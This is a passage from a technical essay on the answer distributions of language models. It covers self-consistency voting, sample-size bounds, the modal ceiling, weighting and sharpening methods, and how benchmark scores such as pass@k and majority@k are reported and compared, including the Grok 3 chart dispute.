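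A model's final-answer distribution can differ greatly with and without reasoning. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Carlon and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy at 50.4% with no reasoning and 76.8% with full reasoning chains. Accuracy doesn't capture the whole difference, because the two distributions can be far apart even on a question where both favour the correct option.

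An average over questions can also hide changes in opposite directions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues report MMLU-Pro results for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off and on:

| Subject | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | 64.4 | 76.4 |
| Law | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Engineering | 35.9 | 27.0 |

Turning thinking on adds 12 points in mathematics and subtracts nearly 9 in engineering. But the "thinking off" column doesn't show direct answers. Those responses still averaged 893 tokens, compared with 3,904 with thinking on, because the model had moved some of its reasoning into the visible response. Estimating the direct-answer distribution requires preventing the model from reasoning before it answers.

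In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) measured how frontier models perform without a chain of thought on over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They express the result as a time horizon, the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. GPT-5.5's horizon without a chain was just over 3 minutes, and this kind of horizon has doubled roughly every year. In a blog post about the same study, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they compare this rate with an earlier estimate that the horizon doubles every 182 days for models that write chains. They explain that the trends diverge after GPT-4 because most gains since then have come from written reasoning. The comparison is loose because the earlier estimate used long software tasks, but it suggests that the direct-answer distribution is becoming a worse substitute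 for the answer distribution.

Some models write a chain of thought on some runs and skip it on others within a single setting. InternVL3, another of the models in *When Thinking Hurts*, had a false-positive rate of 13.1% when it skipped the chain and 6.0% when it wrote one. We can't attribute this difference to the chain, because the model may skip it on particular kinds of questions. But the answer distribution of such a model includes the runs without a chain, and dropping them would change it.

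### Weighting transcripts by their probability

The definition of m adds up transcript probabilities, so it seems natural to weight each sampled transcript by its probability before adding up the votes. This counts the probability twice. A transcript y already turns up in the sample with probability p(y | x), and the weight multiplies by p(y | x) again. If r(y) is the answer in transcript y, then the average weight going to answer a has the expected value

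Σ p(y | x)², summed over all transcripts y with r(y) = a

This sum of squares favours answers reached by a few probable transcripts over answers reached by many less probable ones. In the toy question, A gets 0.4² = 0.16 and B gets 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so B's share falls from 0.60 to 0.53. If ten transcripts with probability 0.06 each had led to B, its total probability would still be 0.60, but its sum of squares would be only 0.036, far below A's 0.16.

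The sum of squares also differs from the square of the sum, which marginal sharpening uses at a power of 2. Arzhantsev and colleagues show how to estimate the square of the sum by drawing two independent chains, multiplying the probabilities they give to the same answer, and averaging over many pairs. For B in the toy question, this gives 0.36. Weighting transcripts instead corresponds to power sampling, an earlier method that raises the probability of each whole transcript to a power.

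The effect is extreme in long transcripts. If two transcripts both have a geometric mean probability of 0.9 per token, but one has 200 tokens and the other 300, the shorter one gets about 38,000 times as much weight. In practice, the weighted vote will nearly always return the answer of the most probable transcript in the sample.

Wang and colleagues tested several weightings in 2022 with PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time, on three sets of arithmetic word problems. These are their accuracies:

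| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 |
| Sum of transcript probabilities | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Sum of length-normalised probabilities | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 |
| Plain vote | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 |
| Average length-normalised probability per answer | 22.1 | 59.7 | 40.5 |

The unnormalised sum did about as well as greedy decoding, which makes sense if a single transcript dominates the sum. Length normalisation replaces a transcript's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that these means were nearly equal across transcripts, so the weights hardly changed the vote, even though normalising doesn't really correct the double counting. The last row divides each answer's total by its number of votes, which discards the frequencies. An answer that appears once, in a transcript with a high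 weight, can then beat one that appears thirty times.

The sum of squares describes this experiment only approximately. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 transcripts per question at temperature 0.7, drawing each token from the 40 most probable. The chance of sampling a transcript therefore differed from its probability under the unmodified model, and the expected total is the sum, over all transcripts, of the product of these two probabilities.

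The correct weight for a transcript y drawn from a different sampler is p(y | x)/q(y | x), where p and q are the probabilities that the model and the sampler, respectively, produce y given x. When the sampler is the model itself, every weight is 1 and the weighted count is the plain count. The ratio varies enormously for long chains, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* replaces the chain's part of it with a per-token geometric mean, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. Weighting also cannot recover transcripts that truncation has made impossible to draw.

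In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) sample chains from a separately trained model, let a second model answer, and average the second model's probability for each chain and answer, divided by length. They describe the result as an estimate of the marginal likelihood, but they don't divide by the first model's probability of each chain. The result therefore still depends on how often the first model writes each chain, so it isn't an estimate of m. It may still be a useful score for ranking answers, and they report good results with it.

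Zhou, Tan and colleagues add up the probabilities of the distinct sampled transcripts that lead to a, counting each one once. This gives a lower bound on m(a | x), which becomes exact in the toy question once all three chains have appeared. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but the rate depends on how many transcripts lead to the answer. If k equally probable transcripts lead to an answer with probability p, the expected shortfall after n runs is a fraction (1 − p/k)^n of p. For B in the toy question, this fraction is 3% after ten runs. For a real model, k is so large that the fraction stays close to 1.

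Long chains pose a further problem because two runs almost never produce the same transcript. If all the transcripts in a sample are distinct, counting each one once makes no difference, and the sum is just n times the double-counted average. Zhou, Tan and colleagues nevertheless found that their summing method performed about as well as a plain vote on four mathematics benchmarks. Elsewhere in the paper they describe perplexity as a geometric mean of token probabilities, so their implementation may use length-normalised weights, which would explain the similarity.

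### Grouping free-form answers

Counting strings works badly when one answer can take many forms. Arzhantsev and colleagues sampled Qwen3-8B 32 times per question and found that majority voting raised its accuracy from 0.845 to 0.932 on MATH-500, where software can check whether two expressions are equal. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose only from 0.296 to 0.309, probably in part because correct programs rarely match as strings. Zhou, Tan and colleagues group programs by their behaviour on test cases, but explanations and summaries have no such test.

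Semantic entropy is a common approach for prose answers. It samples several answers and groups two together if a language model judges that each implies the other. The share of samples in each group estimates the probability of that meaning, and the entropy of these shares measures how uncertain the sampled model is. With few samples, the entropy tends to be too low, partly because it leaves out meanings that were never sampled.

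Universal self-consistency gives all the sampled responses to a language model and asks it to select the most consistent one. It doesn't require grouping the responses explicitly, but it returns no probabilities, so it doesn't estimate the distribution.

The model that groups answers by meaning also makes mistakes, and drawing more samples doesn't average them out. Suppose meaning A has probability 0.4 and meaning B has 0.6, and the grouping model wrongly assigns 20% of B answers to A and 5% of A answers to B. B's expected share is then 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, so the two meanings appear to be tied. People can estimate the two error rates by labeling a subset of the answers by hand, then use them to recover B's probability: (0.50 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.60.

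With pairwise comparisons, larger samples can make the problem worse. Suppose a sample of 64 contains 38 B answers and 26 A answers, and the software merges two groups whenever the judge matches any member of one with any member of the other. There are 988 pairs with one answer from each group. If the judge wrongly matches one such pair in a thousand, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that a false match will merge everything into one group. A sample of 16 with 10 B answers and 6 A answers has only 60 such pairs, and the chance is about 6%. Comparing each new answer with one representative of each group takes far fewer judgements, but the result then depends on the order of the answers and the choice of representatives.

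## Choosing one answer by voting

Most people who sample a model repeatedly want a single answer. Self-consistency returns the most frequent answer among K transcripts. This is an estimate of the modal answer, and it will match the modal answer once K is large enough, unless two answers are exactly tied for the highest probability.

The vote discards the rest of the distribution. If one model gives B a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, a large enough vote returns B for both. The vote counts would show the difference without extra computation, so they are worth keeping.

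The result of a vote over a limited number of samples is also random, so it can differ from the modal answer. Benchmark reports call the accuracy of such a vote majority@k.

### Results from 2022 to 2026

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four language models of 20 to 540 billion parameters. These models had no built-in reasoning mode, so the prompt included worked examples that led them to write a short chain of reasoning before answering. For each question, they sampled 40 transcripts and took a vote on the final answer. They repeated this 10 times and compared the average accuracy with that of greedy decoding on the same prompt. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gains were smaller for two smaller models, LaMDA-137B (17.1% to 27.7%) and UL2-20B (4.1% to 7.3%). Most of the improvement usually came from the first 5 or 10 transcripts.

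Returning the answer of the most probable transcript in the sample also beat greedy decoding, but by much less than voting did with the same number of samples. The vote's improvement therefore came mainly from counting how many transcripts reached each answer.

Voting still helps newer models, though mostly on harder benchmarks. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, compared greedy decoding with a vote over 50 samples at temperature 0.7 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. These are four of their seven tasks:

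| Task | Greedy decoding | Vote over 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0 | 49.8 |
| ROCStories (short everyday stories) | 65.2 | 65.3 |

There is little room for improvement on GSM8K. Voting adds almost nothing on ROCStories even though there is plenty of room for improvement, so low accuracy alone doesn't mean that voting will help.

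### How many samples a vote needs

The number of samples depends mainly on the margin, Δ, which is the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. To see why, take the modal answer and one rival, and score each sample +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The rival can win the vote only if the total score is zero or less. But the expected score per sample is at least Δ, so the total should be around KΔ or higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, puts the probability of a total of zero or less at no more than exp(−KΔ²/2). Adding this up over all the rivals gives

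P(the vote misses the modal answer) ≤ (number of answers − 1) · exp(−KΔ²/2)

With three possible answers, we can make the right-hand side equal to 5% and solve for K:

| Margin | Samples that guarantee an error of at most 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 185 |
| 0.10 | 738 |
| 0.05 | about 2,950 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed. The number of possible answers matters much less because the required sample size grows only with its logarithm. With 101 possible answers and a margin of 0.30, the requirement rises from 82 to 169 samples.

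The bound is conservative. For the toy question, with two answers and a margin of 0.2, it requires 150 samples, but an exact calculation shows that fewer than 70 are enough. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that is never weaker. For each rival, it replaces Δ²/2 in the exponent with (√p − √q)², where p is the probability of the modal answer and q that of the rival.

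The newer bound is little better than the margin bound when two answers share nearly all the probability, but it requires far fewer samples when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the modal answer has probability 0.20 and another 80 answers have 0.01 each. The margin bound requires 409 samples and the newer bound requires 62. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that appears only 20% of the time can win easily if the others all differ. The worst case for a correct answer is when all the wrong samples agree.

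All of these calculations need the margin, which nobody knows before sampling. One could keep sampling until some answer has a significant lead, but an ordinary significance test is invalid if repeated after every sample, because each repetition is another chance of a false positive. *CITE* (2026) develops a test of whether a particular answer is the mode, and this test stays valid no matter when the user stops sampling. The experiments draw 1,000 answers per model and problem and simulate budgets of 64 to 1,024 samples. As a check, they also apply the test to the runner-up, which it should almost never certify as the mode.

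Any test needs many samples to separate two nearly tied answers. If their probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, even the exact calculation requires more than 1,000 samples for an error of 5%. When the margin is that small, reporting both answers would be more informative than drawing enough samples for a decisive vote.

### The modal ceiling

So far, an "error" has meant missing the modal answer. If the modal answer is wrong, a larger sample makes the vote more reliably wrong. The toy question shows both cases:

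| Samples | Vote is right, if B is correct | Vote is right, if A is correct | A appears at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | above 0.99 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | above 0.99 |

Voting keeps getting more accurate with more samples only if the correct answer is the model's most common one, but people still describe voting without this condition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a property of self-consistency that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", the number of samples. Its explanation covers a model that is right more than half the time and a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse. The correct answer is the most common one in both situations.

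Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. They call this limit the modal ceiling. The chance that at least one sample is correct, which they call coverage, keeps rising on every question the model can ever get right.

They measured the gap between the two on public logs of other researchers' samples. One log has 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at temperature 0.8. The other has 10,000 answers per GSM8K problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

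| | 1B model, MATH-500 | 8B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is right | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| The vote is right | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| At least one sample is right | 0.88 | 1.00 |

On MATH-500, the vote plateaued by about 64 samples. Later samples included correct answers to more problems, but the vote didn't select them. These are weak models from 2024, and a better model has a higher ceiling. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.97 on GSM8K.

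The correct answer can win the vote without a majority. Only 20% of the MATH-500 problems had a correct answer in more than half of the samples, yet the vote was right on 45%. More than half of the successful votes were therefore on problems where the model usually failed but its wrong answers were scattered.

Bay and Yearick prove that voting gets worse on any question where the correct answer is possible but not modal. They illustrate this with constructed examples and don't count such questions in their logs, but the table gives a rough count. On 43% of the MATH-500 problems (0.88 − 0.45), a correct answer appeared among the samples but the vote was wrong. If the winning answer was the true mode, a single sample on these problems has some chance of being right, while a vote over many samples has almost none.

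So voting probably hurt on about two-fifths of the problems while it raised average accuracy from 0.27 to 0.45. This can happen because voting can gain much more on one question than it loses on another. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions. On four of them, the correct answer has probability 0.3 and is the most likely answer. On the other six, it has probability 0.1 and isn't the most likely. One sample per question scores 18% on average, and a large vote scores 40%, even though the vote does worse on six of the ten questions.

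*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this pattern for small models on hard science problems. On most of the problems, a 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample, which the paper calls backfire. This result is a good reason to be careful with voting on questions near the limit of a model's ability. For the reason above, it doesn't show that voting lowers the average score.

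However, average accuracy can also fall. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.9 on half of a benchmark's questions and 0.45 on the other half, with a single wrong answer taking the rest. Accuracy is 67.5% with one sample, about 70% with 5, about 58% with 101, and 50% in the limit. The first few samples bring accuracy on the easy questions close to 100%, and after that, more samples mainly lower accuracy on the hard ones. Bay and Yearick use the same mixture of easy and hard questions to explain an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues (2024) that voting accuracy can rise and then fall.

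They also propose a rule for when to stop sampling, which uses the effective number of answers:

effective number of answers = 1 / Σ m(a | x)², summed over all answers a

If n answers are equally probable, this equals n. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two independent samples agree. For the 1B model on MATH-500, the median was about 13, so on a typical problem two samples agreed about one time in 13. Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote needs on the order of this many samples, or a small multiple of that number.

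I would not rely on this rule, because a vote depends on the margin between the two most common answers, and the effective number of answers measures how concentrated the whole distribution is.

Voting on the toy question takes more than 60 samples to reach an error of 5%, even though the question has only 1.9 effective answers. If the answer probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number would rise only to 2.0, but voting would take more than 6,000 samples.

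All of these calculations assume that repeated samples are independent, and the same log supports this assumption. It contains five separate sessions, and Bay and Yearick estimate the correlation between samples from the same session at 0.0007. With that correlation, 256 samples are equivalent to about 217 independent ones.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

The share of samples that agree with the winning answer is an obvious measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that it was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. But it only estimates how often the model gives its most common answer, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

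In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured how closely consensus is linked to correctness. They used a program to draw each dataset as a chart in eight styles, then asked three open vision-language models the same question about every version. The correct answer was known exactly and didn't depend on the style. The models decoded greedily, so differences among a model's answers came from the chart style rather than from sampling different reasoning chains.

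Agreement across the eight drawings was a good but imperfect guide to whether the majority answer was right. In pairs of one chart the majority got right and one it got wrong, the first had higher agreement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. That figure was about 10 percentage points lower on average when the eight answers were sampled from a single drawing.

Khanbayov and Kurban also derive a condition under which agreement guarantees correctness. Suppose the most common wrong answer never has more than 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers. No wrong answer can then have a probability above 1/L, so a modal answer with a higher probability must be right. With L = 2, the threshold is 0.5. With L = 1, all the errors may fall on one answer, and no level of agreement is enough. L = 1 applies to the toy question if A is correct, because B is then the only wrong answer.

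On the charts where the majority was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, corresponding to thresholds of 0.67 to 0.75. Half of those charts had a lower L, so these thresholds are not guarantees. Estimating L also requires questions with known answers, and the estimate may not hold for other questions.

Agreement can even rise while accuracy falls. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one of the models on its own majority answers, without checking whether they were correct. In all five runs, the model's answers then agreed with each other more on chart types it hadn't trained on, while the accuracy of its majority answers on those charts fell by 10 to 27 points. They note that other researchers reported gains from a similar method on natural images, so the outcome may depend on how often the majority was right at the start.

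*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reaches a more negative conclusion. It finds that neither agreement among a few samples nor the entropy of the model's token probabilities can identify the questions on which voting will help. The difference may come from the choice of questions. Agreement easily separates simple questions from hard ones, but this doesn't help if all the questions are hard.

### Raising the ceiling

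The modal ceiling applies to a single answer distribution, so a method can exceed it by using new information or by voting over a different distribution.

Weighted voting adds information by giving each sample a score, perhaps from a separate reward model or from the model's own assessment of its answer. The answer with the highest total score wins. Nguyen and colleagues show that with many samples, this is the answer with the highest product of probability and average score. If A were correct in the toy question and its average score were twice B's, A would win by 0.8 to 0.6. If correct answers scored no higher than wrong ones, the weighted vote would have the same limit as a plain one.

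Returning the single answer with the highest score is riskier. In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, which assumes normally distributed scores, a very large sample favours the answer whose scores vary most, whatever their average. With more samples, a wrong answer is more likely to get a very high score by luck.

Varying the input changes the distribution itself. In the chart study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.4% with one greedy answer, 64.4% with a vote over eight samples for one drawing, and 70.1% with a vote over eight drawings. This doesn't work for every kind of variation. Wang and colleagues put the worked examples for LaMDA-137B in 40 different orders, and a vote over the greedy answers scored 19.2% on GSM8K. A vote over 40 chains sampled from a single prompt scored 27.7%.

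Dufour and colleagues changed the distribution by adding random numbers to the model's token scores. They made 1,000 sets of these numbers, kept each set fixed throughout decoding, and selected the 50 that did best on a small number of labelled examples. A vote over the resulting 50 greedy answers scored 81.3% on MATH-500, compared with 77.7% for ordinary voting. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ordinary voting used no labelled examples. The winning answer is also not an estimate of the original model's modal answer, which matters to anyone who treats that modal answer as the function the model computes.

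### Sharpening transcripts and sharpening answers

Voting is an abrupt way to favour probable answers, and power sampling and marginal sharpening are gentler. Power sampling raises each transcript's probability to a power α greater than 1, while marginal sharpening does the same to each answer's total probability. Both then rescale the results to sum to 1.

In the toy question, answer A has one transcript with probability 0.4, and answer B has two with probability 0.3 each. At exponent 4, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162. Marginal sharpening gives A the same weight but gives B a weight of 0.6⁴ = 0.1296.

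| Exponent | Power sampling: A, B | Marginal sharpening: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.16, 0.84 |
| No limit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

As the exponent grows, power sampling approaches a perfect search for the most probable transcript, while marginal sharpening approaches a vote over unlimited samples.

The power-sampling column matches the low-temperature result for this question in an earlier section, but only because the first token determines the whole chain. Suppose chains 2 and 3 share a first token with probability 0.6 and split evenly at the second. At temperature 0.25, the first-token weights are 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so B gets probability 0.84. Power sampling still gives A 0.61, because the chains have the same probabilities as before. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ in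 general. Power sampling favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations, while a low temperature favours tokens with a high total probability over all their continuations.

Karan and Du can't compute the rescaled probabilities of all transcripts, so they approximate power sampling by repeated revision. Their algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. With exponent 4, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, but generated nearly nine times as many tokens as usual. Low-temperature sampling reached 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't require the new algorithm. Their main results don't include a majority vote, which would have been the natural comparison for that number of tokens.

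Marginal sharpening has a simple exact algorithm when α is a whole number and answers are short. The algorithm draws α answers, returns the answer if they all agree, and starts again if they don't. All α samples equal a with probability m(a | x)^α, which is the weight marginal sharpening gives to a. For the toy question at exponent 4, this takes about 26 samples on average. At exponent 32 it would take hundreds of millions, and for long answers such as programs, the samples might never agree.

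Arzhantsev and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They draw 32 reasoning chains, then write one shared answer token by token. At each step, they compute how probable every token is after each chain and multiply these probabilities, so a token scores high only if it is probable after many of the chains. A variant splits the chains into groups, multiplies within each group and averages across groups. The method is approximate because it chooses each token without accounting for how well the chains will agree on the rest of the answer.

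They tested Qwen3-8B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The ranges cover four ways of dividing the 32 chains into groups.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.296 |
| Vote over 32 samples | 0.932 | 0.854 | 0.309 |
| Marginal sharpening | 0.924–0.928 | 0.860–0.884 | 0.343–0.349 |

On MATH-500, voting answers two to four more of the 500 problems correctly, which is practically a tie. We should expect this, since both methods tend to pick the most common answer.

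HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench answers are programs, which rarely match as strings. If all 32 programs are different, each gets one vote, and the winner is no better than a random sample. Marginal sharpening avoids this by computing how probable each token is after every chain, even if the chains would have led to different programs. Two chains might produce different variable names if the model finished them separately, but once the shared answer contains a name, the same next line of code can be probable after both.

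Marginal sharpening targets a distribution over strings, so probability is still split among equivalent programs. The improvement on code probably comes from using probabilities instead of the counts used in voting.

The evidence that answers are a better target than transcripts is also limited. Power sampling was too slow to finish on Qwen3-8B, so the only direct comparison on code is for smaller models. For Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, power sampling scored 0.303 and marginal sharpening 0.303 to 0.314, while voting scored 0.274. On HumanEval+, the gap between power sampling and marginal sharpening was somewhat larger, at 0.890 against 0.902 to 0.939. Marginal sharpening has a clearer advantage in speed. On one GPU, with Qwen3-4B and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it took about 3 minutes per HumanEval+ problem, while power sampling took 115 minutes.

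Power sampling returns a complete transcript, including a chain of reasoning that leads to its answer. Marginal sharpening bases its answer on 32 chains together, so a reader who wants to check the reasoning has no single chain to follow.

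## Reporting and comparing benchmark scores

A benchmark score reduces many answer distributions, one per question, to a single number. Evaluators commonly use one of three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that one sample is right. Majority@k, which some developers call cons@k (for "consensus"), is the chance that the most frequent answer among k samples is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. The benchmark score is the average of the chosen measure over all questions.

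All three can be computed from the same stored transcripts, so a large gap between two published numbers may reflect only a different choice of summary statistic.

### Two questions with the same pass@1

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly with probability 0.4. Its wrong samples all give different answers on the first question and the same answer on the second.

| k | Pass@k, both questions | Majority@k, wrong answers scattered | Majority@k, wrong answers agree |
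|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 25 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.15 |

Pass@k depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it is 1 − 0.6^k on both questions. The vote also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. On the first question, the correct answer wins if it appears at least twice. If it appears once, it ties with k − 1 wrong answers and wins with probability 1/k. On the second question, it needs more than half of the votes. As k grows, the vote converges to the most probable answer, which is correct on the first question and wrong on the second.

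The choice between the scores depends on how people will use the model. Pass@1 applies when a user asks once, and majority@k applies when a user draws k samples and takes the most common answer. Pass@k applies when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct sample. Bay and Yearick point out that most tasks have no reliable checker, and that a wrong program can still pass a limited set of tests.

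A benchmark's average pass@1 doesn't determine its pass@k. If every question has a correct-answer probability of 0.4, pass@1 is 40% and pass@5 is 92%. If 40% of the questions have probability 1 and the rest have probability 0, pass@1 and pass@5 are both 40%. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average, any spread in difficulty lowers pass@k below its value when all questions are equally difficult. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten samples miss the correct answer on 9.1% of questions, compared with 0.1% if every question had probability 0.5.

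Pass@k therefore has to be estimated question by question. Given n stored samples of which c are correct, the standard unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no correct sample. With 20 samples, 8 of them correct, and k = 9, the estimate is 1 − 220/167,960, or 0.999. Putting 8/20 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.990, and this shortcut is too low on average.

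### What incomplete logs leave open

Many evaluation logs record only whether each response was correct. That is enough to compute pass@k, but it can leave the accuracy of voting very uncertain. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give the example of a model that answers a question 20 times and is correct 8 times. An evaluator draws nine of the 20 responses at random and takes a vote, breaking ties at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers, although the log is the same in both cases.

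These two figures are the extremes. When two groups of wrong responses merge, the merged group is at least as likely to outnumber the correct responses, so accuracy can't rise. Accuracy is therefore lowest when all the wrong responses agree and highest when they all differ. The proof requires that all correct responses count as one answer, which holds for most multiple-choice and numerical questions but not for programs compared as strings.

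Two more counts narrow the range. The first is the number of responses without a valid answer, which count as samples but add no votes. If a question has one correct response and two invalid ones, a vote over all three is always right. If the two were valid wrong answers instead, the vote would be right at most a third of the time. The second is the number of answer options. A question with ten options has only nine possible wrong answers, so if more than nine valid responses are wrong, some of them must agree.

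Gui and colleagues measured the effect on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They used 80 stored responses from four model configurations to each of 3,600 questions, with nine votes per question.

| What the log records | Uncertainty about voting accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 16.3 to 33.5 |
| The same, plus the number of invalid responses | 11.4 to 21.5 |
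| The same, plus the number of options | 7.8 to 14.0 |
| A count of every answer | 0 |

The actual voting accuracies ranged from 39.1% to 66.0%, so with the least informative log the uncertainty is about as large as the differences between the models. None of this uncertainty is sampling error, so logging more responses in the same way would not remove it.

Incomplete logs are even less useful for deciding how many votes to use. Gui and colleagues asked whether 17 votes would beat 9. They obtained much narrower ranges by requiring the same set of wrong answers for both numbers of votes, but the range for the average gain still included zero in all four configurations. The full counts showed gains of 0.19 to 0.56 points.

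An evaluator who knows how many times each answer appeared can calculate the average majority-vote result over every possible batch of nine. Gui and colleagues give an algorithm that does this without listing the batches. Averaging over batches makes better use of the data than taking a single vote. For example, 64 samples provide only one trial of majority@64 per question, but they give a much steadier estimate of majority@9.

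The counts still depend on the rule for extracting answers and handling invalid responses. Gui and colleagues found a voting accuracy of 54.92% for one small mathematics model on MATH-500 when they applied a mathematical checker to each response. When they accepted only the last boxed expression, 36.50% of responses had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.36%. In an older set of logs, 22.64% of responses were invalid, and counting them all as the same wrong answer changed accuracy by up to 49.11 points.

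For each question, an evaluator should therefore record how many times each distinct answer appeared, how many responses had no valid answer, and which answer is correct. Keeping the transcripts is better still, because others can then recount using a different answer rule.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, employees of two AI companies argued publicly about a chart that mixed these scores. xAI had tested its new model, Grok 3, on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported a score of 93.3% "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", meaning a vote over 64 samples.

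Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* collects the disputed benchmark scores, which compare Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" effort setting.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | not shown |

Both Grok models' voting scores beat o3-mini's single-sample score, but o3-mini leads when each model gets one sample. An OpenAI employee objected on X that the comparison mixed the two kinds of score. Another, Boris Power, accused the Grok team of choosing to "cheat and deceive in evals" and claimed that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts.

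Babuschkin had a point about how the chart was drawn. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, used solid bars for single-sample accuracy and shading above them for a vote over 64 samples. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, noted that readers often missed what the shading meant. But OpenAI's 2024 chart showed both scores for the models it compared, while xAI's had no vote score for o3-mini. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI later showed that o3-mini with one sample beat the older o1 even when o1 had 64. That comparison favours the older model, which makes the newer one's lead more convincing, whereas xAI's comparison favoured its own new model.

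xAI did not hide the lower numbers. It labelled the 93.3% as cons@64, and according to Data Phoenix its announcement included the single-sample scores too. The label was easy to misread, though. One X user wondered whether the lighter part of the bars meant "best of N", which usually refers to picking the sample that a scoring model likes most.

These figures support Power's claim about "every eval" only for single samples on the one exam they cover. We can't tell from the chart whether o3-mini would also have won with 64 votes, because a model's gain from voting depends on its wrong answers. For example, Grok 3 mini is ahead of Grok 3 with one sample but falls behind it after a vote.

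OpenAI's 2024 results contain a similar reversal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 beat its preview version by 77.3% to 73.3% with one sample, but the preview version led by 78.3% to 78.0% after a vote. On the biology questions in that set, voting lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%. The preview version's lead and the drop in biology are small and could be chance, but they are a reason not to estimate a competitor's score with voting by adding a typical gain to its single-sample score.

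A vote over 64 samples uses about 64 times as much compute as one sample from the same model, but one sample at high effort may use far more compute than one at low effort. Using the same number of samples doesn't guarantee equal compute, so a fair comparison also needs the number of tokens or the price.

### One model, two harnesses

On some benchmarks, finishing one task takes many calls to the model, and a program called a harness manages them. The harness passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions, and determines what the model can read from earlier calls. One such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing.

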